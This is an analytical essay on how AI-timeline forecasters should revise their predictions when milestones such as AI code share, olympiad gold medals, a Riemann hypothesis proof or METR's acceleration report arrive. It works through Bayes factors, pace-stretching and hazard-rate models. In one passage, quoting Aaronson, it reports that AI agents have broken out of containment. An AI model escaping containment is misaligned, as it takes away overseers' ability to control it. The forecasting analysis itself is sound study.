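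The forecast failed badly if it meant all code everywhere. The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot about it, and the chatbot gave it an F and estimated that AI wrote 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn’t moved* cites a similar figure of 26.9%, from data on 4.2 million developers. It also traces a popular figure of 41% to a statistic about users of one coding assistant, which a commentator had extended to all code.

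The figures for Anthropic are hard to compare because they count different things. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reported that the head of the company's coding tool had written no code himself for more than two months. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that the company put AI's share of all merged code at just over 80% in May 2026. Depending on what is counted, "AI writes 90% of the code at a leading company" may have come true in autumn 2025, or may still have been untrue the following May. An early milestone justifies a larger factor than a late one, so forecasters who disagreed only about what to count would revise by different amounts.

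Even a precise count of the lines AI writes is only loosely related to how much AI speeds up the work. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90% of merged lines, because AI easily generates a lot of code of little value. One reader replied that good teams check what they merge, and expected at least a fourfold gain. Redwood Research still thought merged lines were worth tracking, because they are easier to measure than the speed-up.

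### The Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project defines the Automated Coder as a coding AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than lose the AI. This definition avoids the problem with counting lines of code, because the AI must be doing nearly everything the engineers do, including work that a line count would miss. An AI that only wrote throwaway scripts, or that was built to pass one test, could not meet it.

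The drawback is that no company is likely to face the choice. It can keep both the AI and the engineers, and it will probably keep the engineers for as long as they add anything. Outsiders could watch for layoffs, but a company might dismiss engineers before the milestone to save money, or keep them after it to supervise the AI. Its managers might disagree about which they would choose. It could take months after the milestone was reached for anyone to be sure of it.

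The AI Futures Project therefore estimates the date from things it can measure more directly. Its mid-2026 update used METR's time horizon, AI companies' revenue, and how much AI speeds up those companies' programmers. Each measure needs a threshold, and the thresholds are guesses. The group was unsure whether any finite time horizon would be enough. Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20 times. He put the current speed-up at 2, based on evidence that ranged from 1.04 in a METR study to 4 in a survey of Anthropic's staff.

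The Automated Coder is a good target event, but a factor should be attached to something people can observe. Redwood Research suggests that if Anthropic considers its code share important, it should publish the figure in an official document, such as a new model's technical report, and explain how it measured it. A forecaster could name that document and method in the milestone's definition.

### When developers aim at the milestone

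A milestone becomes weaker evidence when people work towards it directly. In April 2026, Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* reported that the AI-generated share of Google's new code had risen from 25% in 2024 to 75%, and that Meta was aiming for similar levels. According to MobileSyrup, Meta expected 65% of the engineers in one division to write 75% of their code with AI. Under such targets, the share of code written with AI can rise even if the AI does not improve.

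Suppose a milestone has an 80% chance of occurring in a short timeline and a 10% chance in a long one, so the likelihood ratio is 8. Companies then pursue the milestone, and their effort alone achieves it in half the cases where they would otherwise have missed it. The chances rise to 90% and 55%, and the ratio falls to about 1.6. This is mostly because the chance in the long timeline rises so much, since companies would otherwise have missed the milestone more often there.

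A milestone can also show less when a specialised system reaches it. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof on millions of problems in the weeks before the 2024 olympiad and kept training it on variations of the contest problems during the attempt. Epoch AI warned before the 2025 contest that even a gold from AlphaProof might reveal nothing new. The score needed for a medal depends on how the human contestants do, and a problem that is hard for people may suit a machine. A former contestant who commented on Christiano's post said that a program built for the right types of problem might have scored 35 points out of 42 at the 2015 olympiad without coming close to solving the sixth problem.

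A specialised success is still informative if the same method would work elsewhere. To find out whether it would, a forecaster can define two milestones, one that any system can meet and one that requires a general-purpose model, and give the second a larger factor.

### Problems named long in advance

"AI solves an open problem in mathematics" is a weak milestone because so many problems are open. Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the 2024 olympiad problems, made this point in the discussion of DeepMind's result. He said that a list of 1,000 unsolved problems probably includes a few with simple solutions that people have missed. If it includes two, an AI that tries the whole list may solve both, even if the other 998 are far beyond it. But a forecaster who picked one problem at random beforehand would have only a 0.2% chance of picking one of those two. A famous problem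 should be even less likely to have a simple solution, because generations of mathematicians have already looked for one.

In the same discussion, Buzzard noticed that he would object to any test. If the test were to prove a known theorem, the AI might have seen the proof, and contest problems require only known techniques. He could ask for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, but "everyone knows this is ridiculous". He concluded, "So clearly I'll never be happy!" In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude.

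Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's argument that this result differs from earlier ones. Yudkowsky wrote that people could reasonably ask whether the famous problems AI had solved before were just the ones that happened to be easier for AI. The Riemann hypothesis, however, was the challenge people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He added that the methods should work for anything with a definite test, including making AI better at improving AI. He compared the proof to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is below weapons grade, though the same process might reach it.

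Yudkowsky's first point is convincing. Someone who would have been equally impressed by a proof of any of the six then-unsolved Millennium Prize Problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis, gave AI six chances, far fewer than a thousand. His claim that the methods will generalise needs separate evidence, because a computer can check a proof completely but cannot check much of what top experts do. Naming a problem also leaves open how much human help is allowed. Alpöge wrote that he had guided the work to the right setting before Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". A forecaster who wanted to detect AI working alone might count that as only a partial success.

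### Discounting milestones after they are passed

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) objected to a "neverending shell game" in which people insist that nobody ever doubted AI's latest achievement, and promise to reconsider after the next one. He was writing in September, a week after news that AI had helped to solve another Millennium problem, on the equations of fluid flow. He recalled that twenty years earlier he and his sceptical colleagues would have named warning signs such as AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving Millennium problems, both of which had now happened. His test is whether people twenty years ago would have seen the recent news as the start of an AI takeoff, and he thinks they clearly would have.

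His complaint is sound because updates on success and failure must balance. Suppose a sceptic gives a milestone a 20% chance, and would lower the probability of a short timeline by a tenth if it did not occur. To be consistent, the sceptic must multiply the original probability by 1.4 if it does occur. Anyone who doesn't count the success as evidence shouldn't have counted the years of failure either.

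Aaronson's test depends on remembering or imagining what people would have thought in 2006, and those people may have been wrong about which tasks require general intelligence. Discounting a milestone is also sometimes legitimate. Before the 2025 olympiad, Epoch AI wrote that a gold medal would reveal little unless the problems demanded creativity. Afterward, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five problems AI had solved were no harder than ones it could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder. This differs from the shell game because Epoch AI had published its reason before seeing the result.

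### Writing down the factor first

A forecaster can guard against both overreacting to a result and discounting it too much by listing the likely outcomes beforehand and assigning each a factor. The table below does this for an invented forecast made before an olympiad. Each factor multiplies the probability of a short timeline, which starts at 20%.

| Outcome | Chance beforehand | Factor | Short timeline afterwards |
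|---|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose model wins gold under contest conditions | 10% | 2.0 | 40% |
| AI reaches a gold score only with a specialised system or extra time | 15% | 1.2 | 24% |
| The best AI reaches silver or bronze | 30% | 1.0 | 20% |
| No AI reaches a medal score | 45% | 0.71 | 14% |

The factors average 1 when weighted by their chances, as they must. The forecaster can't later treat a specialised gold as the full milestone or dismiss a general-purpose gold as something everyone expected. The list should also specify who will judge the result and by what date.

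Some results will still come about in ways nobody foresaw. The forecaster should then publish the revision promised for that outcome, followed by a separate correction that gives its reason. Readers can check whether the forecaster would have applied the same reason to a failure. For instance, someone who discounts a gold medal because the problems suited machines should also discount a poor score on problems that did not suit them.

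## Milestones as measures and causes of the pace of progress

If a milestone shows how fast AI is improving, forecasters can re-estimate that speed and use it in a model of future progress to calculate a new date, instead of judging a factor for the milestone. They still need judgment to choose the model's assumptions, but readers can change one and see how far the date moves.

### Stretching a dated scenario

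The simplest such model is a dated scenario. Kokotajlo described the procedure in the AI Futures Project's mid-2026 update. A forecaster writes a detailed scenario, waits, and checks whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the forecaster estimates their speed relative to the scenario and stretches or compresses the remaining time by a corresponding factor.

In the scenario *AI 2027*, a company fully automates coding around the start of 2027. Lifland recalled in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that this timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing.

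The *pace factor* is the observed speed of progress divided by the speed the scenario assumed. The scenario came out in April 2025, or 2025.25, so the project's calculation is

arrival date = 2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / pace factor

At 75% of the scenario's pace, the original 1.75 years become 2.33.

| Pace factor | Years from April 2025 to the Automated Coder | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.92 | March 2028 |
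| 65% | 2.69 | December 2027 |
| 70% | 2.50 | October 2027 |
| 75% | 2.33 | August 2027 |
| 90% | 1.94 | March 2027 |

The project rounds the 75% result to mid-2027 and the 60% result to early 2028. In mid-2026 it put the actual pace at 70% to 90%.

Estimating the pace of progress takes more judgment than stretching a forecast's dates to match it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's predictions with actual results on a range of measures. OpenAI's revenue had reached about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation had reached $500 billion by October 2025, later than the scenario's date of June. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.

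Lifland and Kokotajlo's averages across categories of prediction gave a pace of between 58% and 66%, which they summarized as 65%. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They considered this a worse indicator, but at a pace of 84% the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2027, seven months earlier than at 65%.

The later estimate of 70% to 90% partly reflects a change in the grading. The project dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the SWE-bench shortfall no longer counted. It kept the prediction about public attention to AI, which had been the furthest off. Public attention is a fair test of the scenario as a whole, but a drop in attention doesn't itself slow AI progress.

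The formula also assumes that the pace will stay the same. By mid-August 2026, a world moving at 75% of the scenario's pace had reached the point that *AI 2027* dated to April. If progress then sped up to the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2027 instead of August. Progress could also slow. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and the research workforce to grow more slowly than before. Simply stretching the timeline to fit a 65% pace put the period from full coding automation to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for the slower growth moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

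### How the AI Futures Model finds a date

The project makes its main forecasts with a simulation called the AI Futures Model. It runs the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The forecast probability that an Automated Coder arrives by a given date is the share of simulated futures in which one has arrived by then.

Each simulated future tracks *effective compute*, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better software. If a new algorithm reaches the same ability with half the computing power, it doubles effective compute. The model expresses ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to the score. In August 2026 the project put the current score at 161, rising by 15 points a year.

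The model then estimates how much coding human programmers and AI agents can do together at each level of ability. More coding speeds up research, so effective compute grows faster and the agents improve. Until mid-2026, software improvements took effect in the model without the training needed to apply them. Correcting this lowered the model's probability of very fast progress after the Automated Coder.

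The simulation still needs a set level of ability that counts as an Automated Coder. The project originally set this level using only METR's time horizon. It was unclear what length of task to require, and forecasters disagreed about whether each doubling of the time horizon would come sooner than the last. The answer to the second question can change the forecast date enormously. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more ways to set the level, or "anchors".

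One measure is the speed-up that AI gives programmers at the leading companies. The forecasters estimate the current speed-up and how fast it is growing, and the model calculates the ability at which AI alone could do the full range of coding tasks. The other measure is the revenue of the leading AI developer. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, or about tenfold a year. The forecasters expected this growth to slow soon, so they assumed five- to sevenfold a year and guessed how much revenue a company would have when it built an Automated Coder. Revenue is a less direct measure of coding ability because it can also rise when a company devotes more of its computers to serving customers.

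Each forecaster runs the model separately with each anchor, then takes a weighted average of the resulting probabilities, giving most weight to the speed-up. In an invented example, the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 is 60% using the speed-up, 40% using the time horizon and 50% using revenue. With weights of a half, a quarter and a quarter, the combined chance is 52.5%. Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that the three anchors gave him nearly the same date, though they share some inputs.

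### A forecast from three numbers

The project also published a version simple enough to work out by hand. This model tracks the speed-up minus 1, since a speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, and assumes that this quantity doubles at a constant rate. It uses Kokotajlo's estimates of 2 for the current speed-up, 20 for an Automated Coder, and 5 months for the doubling time.

The quantity therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, they take 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The table below changes one of his numbers at a time.

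| Change | Doublings needed | Wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Speed-up today is 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| Speed-up today is 4 | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Threshold is 32 | 5.0 | 25 months | September 2028 |

All of these alternatives come from the project's own discussion. Kokotajlo treated METR's figure of 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, because METR thought programmers who expected AI to help them had been less willing to join its study. The threshold of 32 is the full model's median result.

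The threshold matters less here than the current speed-up, which researchers could in principle measure today. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 delays the date by less than four months, while varying the current speed-up across the range of the evidence moves it by two and a half years.

The evidence for the doubling time is also weak. The speed-up in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the model behind the second survey was unusually far ahead of the company's trend. But the first figure was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second was a different kind of average, so part of the growth may come from the change in method. Kokotajlo's estimate of 5 months partly reflects the opinions of Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher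 at Redwood Research, who both thought the doubling time was longer than the surveys implied.

The full model gives earlier dates than this simple version, mostly because the doubling time shrinks as AI takes over more of the work.

### The criticism of the first model

The model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 depended heavily on that kind of acceleration. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, posted on LessWrong that June, objected to one version in which each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. Such a curve reaches infinity in a finite time. If the first doubling takes 5 months, the next takes 4.5, and infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months.

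This makes the forecast insensitive to what AI can do today. Suppose an Automated Coder appears to be ten doublings of AI's time horizon away. The accelerating curve gets there in 33 months and a steady trend in 50. If the forecaster had overestimated AI's current time horizon by a factor of a thousand, ten more doublings would be needed. The steady trend would then take 100 months, but the accelerating curve only 44.

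The critique also found that a graph the forecasters had shared did not match the model's output. Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge the error, which later affected their grading. Progress in time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as in a central trajectory from the model, but 0.66 times as fast as in the curve on the faulty graph.

The forecasters defended assuming some acceleration. An AI that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, so they argued that the trend must bend upwards before then. This is a reasonable argument for a bend at some stage, but it doesn't show when the bend comes or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last. Lifland had also allowed for mistakes in the model from the beginning. His median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, was 2030 when the model's was December 2028. In August 2026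 he wrote that he was glad he had made this allowance and that the later date looked more accurate. Switching to a coding speed-up answers part of the criticism, because the project thinks the degree of acceleration matters much less for that measure.

### Changed events and changed models

The table below gives the medians that Kokotajlo and Lifland published from April 2025 onwards. "AGI" means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

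| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI: 2028 | AGI: 2031 | |
| July and August 2025 | AGI: end of 2029 | AGI: 2033 | Kokotajlo: a conversation with Greenblatt. Lifland: corrections to the model, and evidence that AI slowed some programmers down |
| November 2025 | AGI: 2030 | AGI: 2035 | Kokotajlo: events slower than *AI 2027*. Lifland: early results from the new model |
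| January 2026 | AGI: December 2030. Automated Coder: late 2029 | AGI: January 2035. Automated Coder: early 2032 | The new model |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder: mid 2028 | Automated Coder: mid 2030 | Faster growth in time horizons, and changes to data and assumptions |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder: November 2027 | Automated Coder: January 2030 | New anchors and small changes to assumptions |

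Much of the move to later dates in 2025 came from changes to the forecasting model. The AI Futures Model, released that December, put full coding automation about three years later than its predecessor did. That change didn't depend on any new events, yet it was twice as large as the shift in April 2026. The AI Futures Project lists the reasons for most of these revisions, but doesn't say how many months each reason accounts for.

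In the AI Futures Project's April 2026 revision, the effects of events and remodelling are hard to separate even for a single input, the doubling time. The project gives three reasons for shortening its estimate: new systems had continued the fast trend, METR had released a new version of its measurements that showed a faster trend than the old one, and the forecasters had analysed the existing data further. Only the first is an event. Lifland's estimate fell from 5.5 months to 4.5, and the project doesn't say how much it would have fallen if METR had kept its old version.

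The August revision moved Kokotajlo's median by about seven months and Lifland's by about five. The project said its forecasts had not changed much. It had changed how it set the threshold and handled training, and had fixed an approximation that ignored the help AI was already giving researchers. A new test of AI's research judgment led Lifland to raise two of his estimates slightly. Kokotajlo set his final date one month earlier than the model's result to account for the pace method.

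Forecasters could separate the effect of events from the effect of changing their model by first running the old model on the new data. The shift from the old forecast to this result would be due to events, and any further shift under the new model would be due to the changes in the model. Readers who distrust the new model could still use the first shift.

### The METR report of November 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then provided unusually direct evidence about the speed of AI research. A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and staff surveys and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed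 about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

These figures are uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

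Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took the report to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast takes much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because research also depends on computing power, which AI assistance does not directly increase. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of an acceleration this large by November at less than 4%.

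The forecasters then filtered the model by keeping its existing assumptions and discarding every simulated future that did not match the observed acceleration. This works the same way as discarding the futures without a milestone in Bayes' theorem, but with thousands of simulated histories instead of three timelines. This time they forecast the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. The median date in the remaining futures was February 2027. Also requiring an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026 gave a later date, because it ruled out many of the futures in which acceleration was growing fastest.

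Filtering gives a reliable answer only if the model is roughly right, and an observation that had less than a 4% chance under the model is a reason to doubt it. Suppose a forecaster had been 90% sure of the model, and thought that an acceleration this large had a 30% chance if the model was wrong. After the report, the probability that the model is wrong rises from 10% to at least 45%. Most of the futures that remain after filtering also have inputs that the forecasters had considered unlikely. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model that might explain the miss, but reached no strong conclusion.

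Treating 1.7 as an exact measurement is also a problem. If total acceleration is 1.4, the lower estimate, the same calculation attributes an acceleration of only 1.3 to AI. Many more of the model's ordinary futures would presumably pass that filter, so the forecast date would move less.

Besides using the filtered model, Lifland and colleagues extrapolated from three trends. The recent trend in AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027, Anthropic's own figures for how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027, and employees' views of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. All the forecasters concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

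The report also reversed one of the project's comparisons with *AI 2027*. In August, the AI-driven speed-up of AI research had been far behind the scenario, which lowered the average pace. By November, the forecasters put it five months ahead. Research at Anthropic can't have gone from far behind to well ahead in three months, so much of the change must come from better information about what was already happening there. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues more broadly that many people should have revised their forecasts months earlier. He agrees with the direction of the report's revision, but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

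### Further along, moving faster, or both

An early milestone can mean that AI is further along than the forecaster thought, that it is improving faster, or both, as Greenblatt concluded from AI's success on large software tasks. In the three-number model with Kokotajlo's estimates, the speed-up should grow from 2 to about 2.5 in three months, leaving 18 months until the Automated Coder. Suppose a survey then measures a speed-up of 3 instead. If AI is further along but the doubling time is still 5 months, the wait is 16 months. If the speed-up minus 1 doubled in those three months and keeps doubling at that rate, the wait is only 10 months. The survey could also be wrong, in which case the date should hardly move.

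One measurement can't decide between these readings, so forecasters who revise after every surprise should wait for a second before changing the assumed speed, or at least give each reading a probability. The second measurement can help because, after another three months, the speed-up should be about 4 if AI was only further along than expected, and 5 if it is moving faster.

A missed milestone can also lower a forecast when progress is faster than its historical rate. In August 2025, Redwood Research published Greenblatt's account of a jump in AI capability that had not happened. He had seen reasonable arguments that larger training runs and much more reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, would bring AI to a time horizon of eight hours by then. Yet the time horizon's doubling time had fallen to around 135 days in 2025, from about 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer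 run. AI was therefore improving around 50% faster than its historical rate, but it lacked the head start that the jump would have provided, and Greenblatt still lowered his forecast.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concluded that AI research was closer to full automation than he had thought and approaching it faster. He treated whether progress would keep accelerating after full automation as a separate question. More capable AI does more research, which produces still more capable AI, but this loop accelerates only if each round of improvement is large enough to make up for the growing difficulty of the next. Davidson considered the report strong evidence for shorter timelines and moderate evidence for continued acceleration after full automation.

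### When one milestone speeds up the next

So far the milestone has mostly served as a measure of progress. Automating coding would also change the speed of later work, and a *multi-state model* can represent this. Statisticians use such models for patients who may go from healthy to ill to dead, with a separate hazard rate for each transition. For AI, the states could be "coding not automated", "coding automated" and "target event reached".

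Suppose the hazard rate for automating coding is 30% a year. The target event has a hazard rate of 2% a year before that and 40% a year afterwards. With a for the first rate, b for the second and c for the third, the chances of being in the first two states after t years are

P(coding not automated) = exp(−(a + b)t)

P(coding automated, target not reached) = a / (a + b − c) × [exp(−ct) − exp(−(a + b)t)]

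The remaining probability is the chance that the target event has happened. After five years, the first state has a probability of 20% and the second 25%, so that chance is 55%.

If a company automates coding today, the hazard rate of the target event rises twentyfold, but the chance that it happens within five years rises only from 55% to 86%, because the original forecast already included a good chance of automated coding. The absence of the milestone is also informative. If two years pass without automated coding or the target event, the chance that the target event happens in the remaining three years is 31%. If a company automates coding at that point, that chance rises to 70%.

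The model also helps show where forecasters disagree. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's report is evidence about automating AI research but not about what comes after it. People with long timelines often expect the later stage to be slow, for instance because AI companies would need to collect data from fields outside AI research. In the table below, such a forecaster gives the target event a hazard rate of only 10% a year after coding is automated. The third column shows what happens if new evidence raises the hazard rate of automating coding from 30% to 60% a year.

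| Hazard rate of the target event after coding is automated | Chance of the target event within five years | If coding is likely to come sooner | If coding is automated today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% a year | 55% | 71% | 86% |
| 10% a year | 25% | 31% | 39% |

The evidence raises the first forecast by 16 points and the second by 6. Even if coding were fully automated today, the second forecaster would still expect to wait more than five years. Only evidence about the later stage, such as AI quickly mastering work that it can't easily practise or check, could change that forecaster's mind.

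Tadepalli's argument applies directly to the project's forecast. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, and in their model, this would be a further milestone of AI research. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments, rather than training, may explain part of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, he could accept that progress has sped up but expect AI's own work to sustain less of it.

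Constant hazard rates are too simple for the later stage because they allow the target event to happen the day after a company automates coding, or decades later. Brendan Halstead, one of the project's forecasters, adjusted for both problems in August 2026. In a quarter of his simulated futures, he required at least six months between the Automated Coder and AI that matches top experts at everything. He also capped the gap at two, five or ten years in most futures, because the model did not include AI speeding up computer hardware design.

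### The six-week training delay

A milestone can slow progress as well as speed it up. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic announced it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Someone who sees AI progress as a series of new models might add six weeks to every forecast.

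Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a simulation to estimate that postponing one training run would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher. Other research continues in the meantime, so staff can keep improving algorithms with the help of existing models, and the postponed run can use those improvements when it starts. Losing 2.5 days over six weeks is equivalent to all progress running about 6% slower during that time.

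Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop later ones. Lifland expects this seemingly smaller step to have a larger effect if the company keeps it up as AI takes over more of the research. In his simulations, it delays the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The lost time accumulates because, with every new model, the company must wait to use the most capable model available for research. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which delays the two milestones in the simulations by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. Those figures assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

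How much a delay slows progress therefore depends more on which part of the research it interrupts than on how long it lasts. Lifland's estimates share the weaknesses of the model that produced them, including its assumptions about how much research can continue without new training runs. If new models matter more to research than the simulation assumes, the six-week delay sets progress back by more than three days.

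A company's decision to delay a model can also be evidence about the company, just as Kennedy's warning was evidence about Soviet missiles. If Anthropic's delay leads outsiders to believe its next model is more capable than they had expected, they could reasonably move their forecasts earlier by more than the few days the delay adds.

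## Double counting: events the forecast had already allowed for

A forecaster may estimate the factor to apply for a milestone years before it is reached. In the meantime, other news makes the milestone more likely, and a consistent forecaster raises the main forecast too. Part of the planned revision has then already happened when the milestone is reached, so applying the whole factor counts the same progress twice.

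### The 2022 bet on an olympiad gold

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how soon an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano set out their estimates the following February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave a gold by the 2025 contest a probability of 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano also wrote down how he would revise his other forecasts if he lost. A gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. (The term usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.)

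That revision multiplies the probability by 1.6 and doubles the odds, from 1 to 3 up to 2 to 3. Since his possible revisions must average out to 25%, his numbers also imply a forecast for the case where no gold came:

(25% − 8% × 40%) / 92% = 23.7%

Failure would have lowered his estimate by little more than one percentage point, which is reasonable for someone who expected failure. He added that he would revise somewhat less if an AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems.

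Christiano also offered Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit" for a win. This bit is a likelihood ratio of 2 between the two forecasters, because Yudkowsky had given the gold twice the probability that Christiano had. It is unrelated to the odds of transformative AI. In the original wording of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, someone who had trusted them equally should give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight after a gold. If there was no gold, Christiano should get 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight (92% / 84%).

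A commenter objected that this was far too much, because neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question, and suggested factors of 1.05 and 1.005 instead. Christiano largely agreed and moved the passage to a footnote. He explained that the bet compared a few hours of thought on each side, while onlookers want to know whose general picture of AI is right.

### What the gold medals added

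In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google each scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, noted that both solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. Christiano confirmed that the bet's condition had been met. Anyone who had adopted his 2022 plan might now have doubled their estimated odds of transformative AI.

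Epoch AI argued that the medals revealed little, based on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, in which 5 is very easy for an olympiad and 50 is "brutal". The five solved problems were rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the unsolved one was rated 50. AI had already solved harder problems than these five. In May, Google had announced that its Deep Think system had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national contest, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 olympiad. The 2025 contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50, where a modest improvement would have shown up.

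Epoch AI did see an advance in reliability. Each system could submit only one answer per problem, and each produced five proofs without a logical gap. A system with an independent 85% chance of solving each of five problems (an invented figure) would solve all five only 44% of the time. AI could therefore have been capable of solving each problem while a gold medal was still uncertain.

Christiano and Epoch AI can both be right, because Christiano's factor is based on comparing a gold medal with what he knew in February 2022, while Epoch AI compared it with what was public in July 2025. Epoch AI also wrote that the result "should certainly update" anyone who hadn't known that AI could solve such problems.

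Mowshowitz (2025), in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, quotes median forecasts for the year an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, 2028 in 2023 and 2026 in 2024. Forecasters had therefore brought the date forward by 17 years before the 2025 medals, which brought it forward by only one more.

### How much of the factor was left

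Suppose a forecaster adopted Christiano's numbers in 2022 and by early 2025 had raised the chance of gold to 80%, because AI was improving. Nothing else has changed, so the forecast for 2040 is still 40% if gold comes and 23.7% if it doesn't. Before the contest, the forecast should already be

80% × 40% + 20% × 23.7% = 36.7%

The odds have risen from 0.33 to 0.58, a probability of 36.7%. Gold raises them to 0.67, a further factor of only 1.15. A forecaster who applied the full factor of 2 to the 36.7% would get 53.7%, far above the planned 40%.

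An 80% chance was close to the market price in early 2025, when *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money market about the bet, reached 81% to 85%. The price then fell to about 40% shortly before the result, according to a comment on *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. It jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. The table shows the forecasts of someone who kept Christiano's two conditional forecasts and always agreed with the market about gold.

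| Date | Chance of gold | Forecast for 2040 | Change in odds since the row above | Factor left on the odds if gold comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 (Christiano's own estimate) | 8% | 25.0% | | 2.00 |
| Early 2025 | 85% | 37.6% | × 1.80 | 1.11 |
| Just before the result | 40% | 30.2% | × 0.72 | 1.54 |
| After OpenAI's announcement | 93% | 38.9% | × 1.47 | 1.05 |
| After confirmation | 100% | 40.0% | × 1.05 | 1.00 |

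The four changes in the odds multiply to 2. The forecaster makes the whole revision that Christiano planned, but in stages, and reverses part of it along the way.

The correct factor in July therefore depended on when the forecaster had last revised. Someone whose forecast dated from early 2025 should have applied 1.11, and someone who had lowered their forecast as the market fell should have applied 1.54. A forecaster who still had 37.6% from the start of the year, but chose the factor using July's market price, would have ended at 48% instead of the correct 40%.

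### Claims that everyone already expected it

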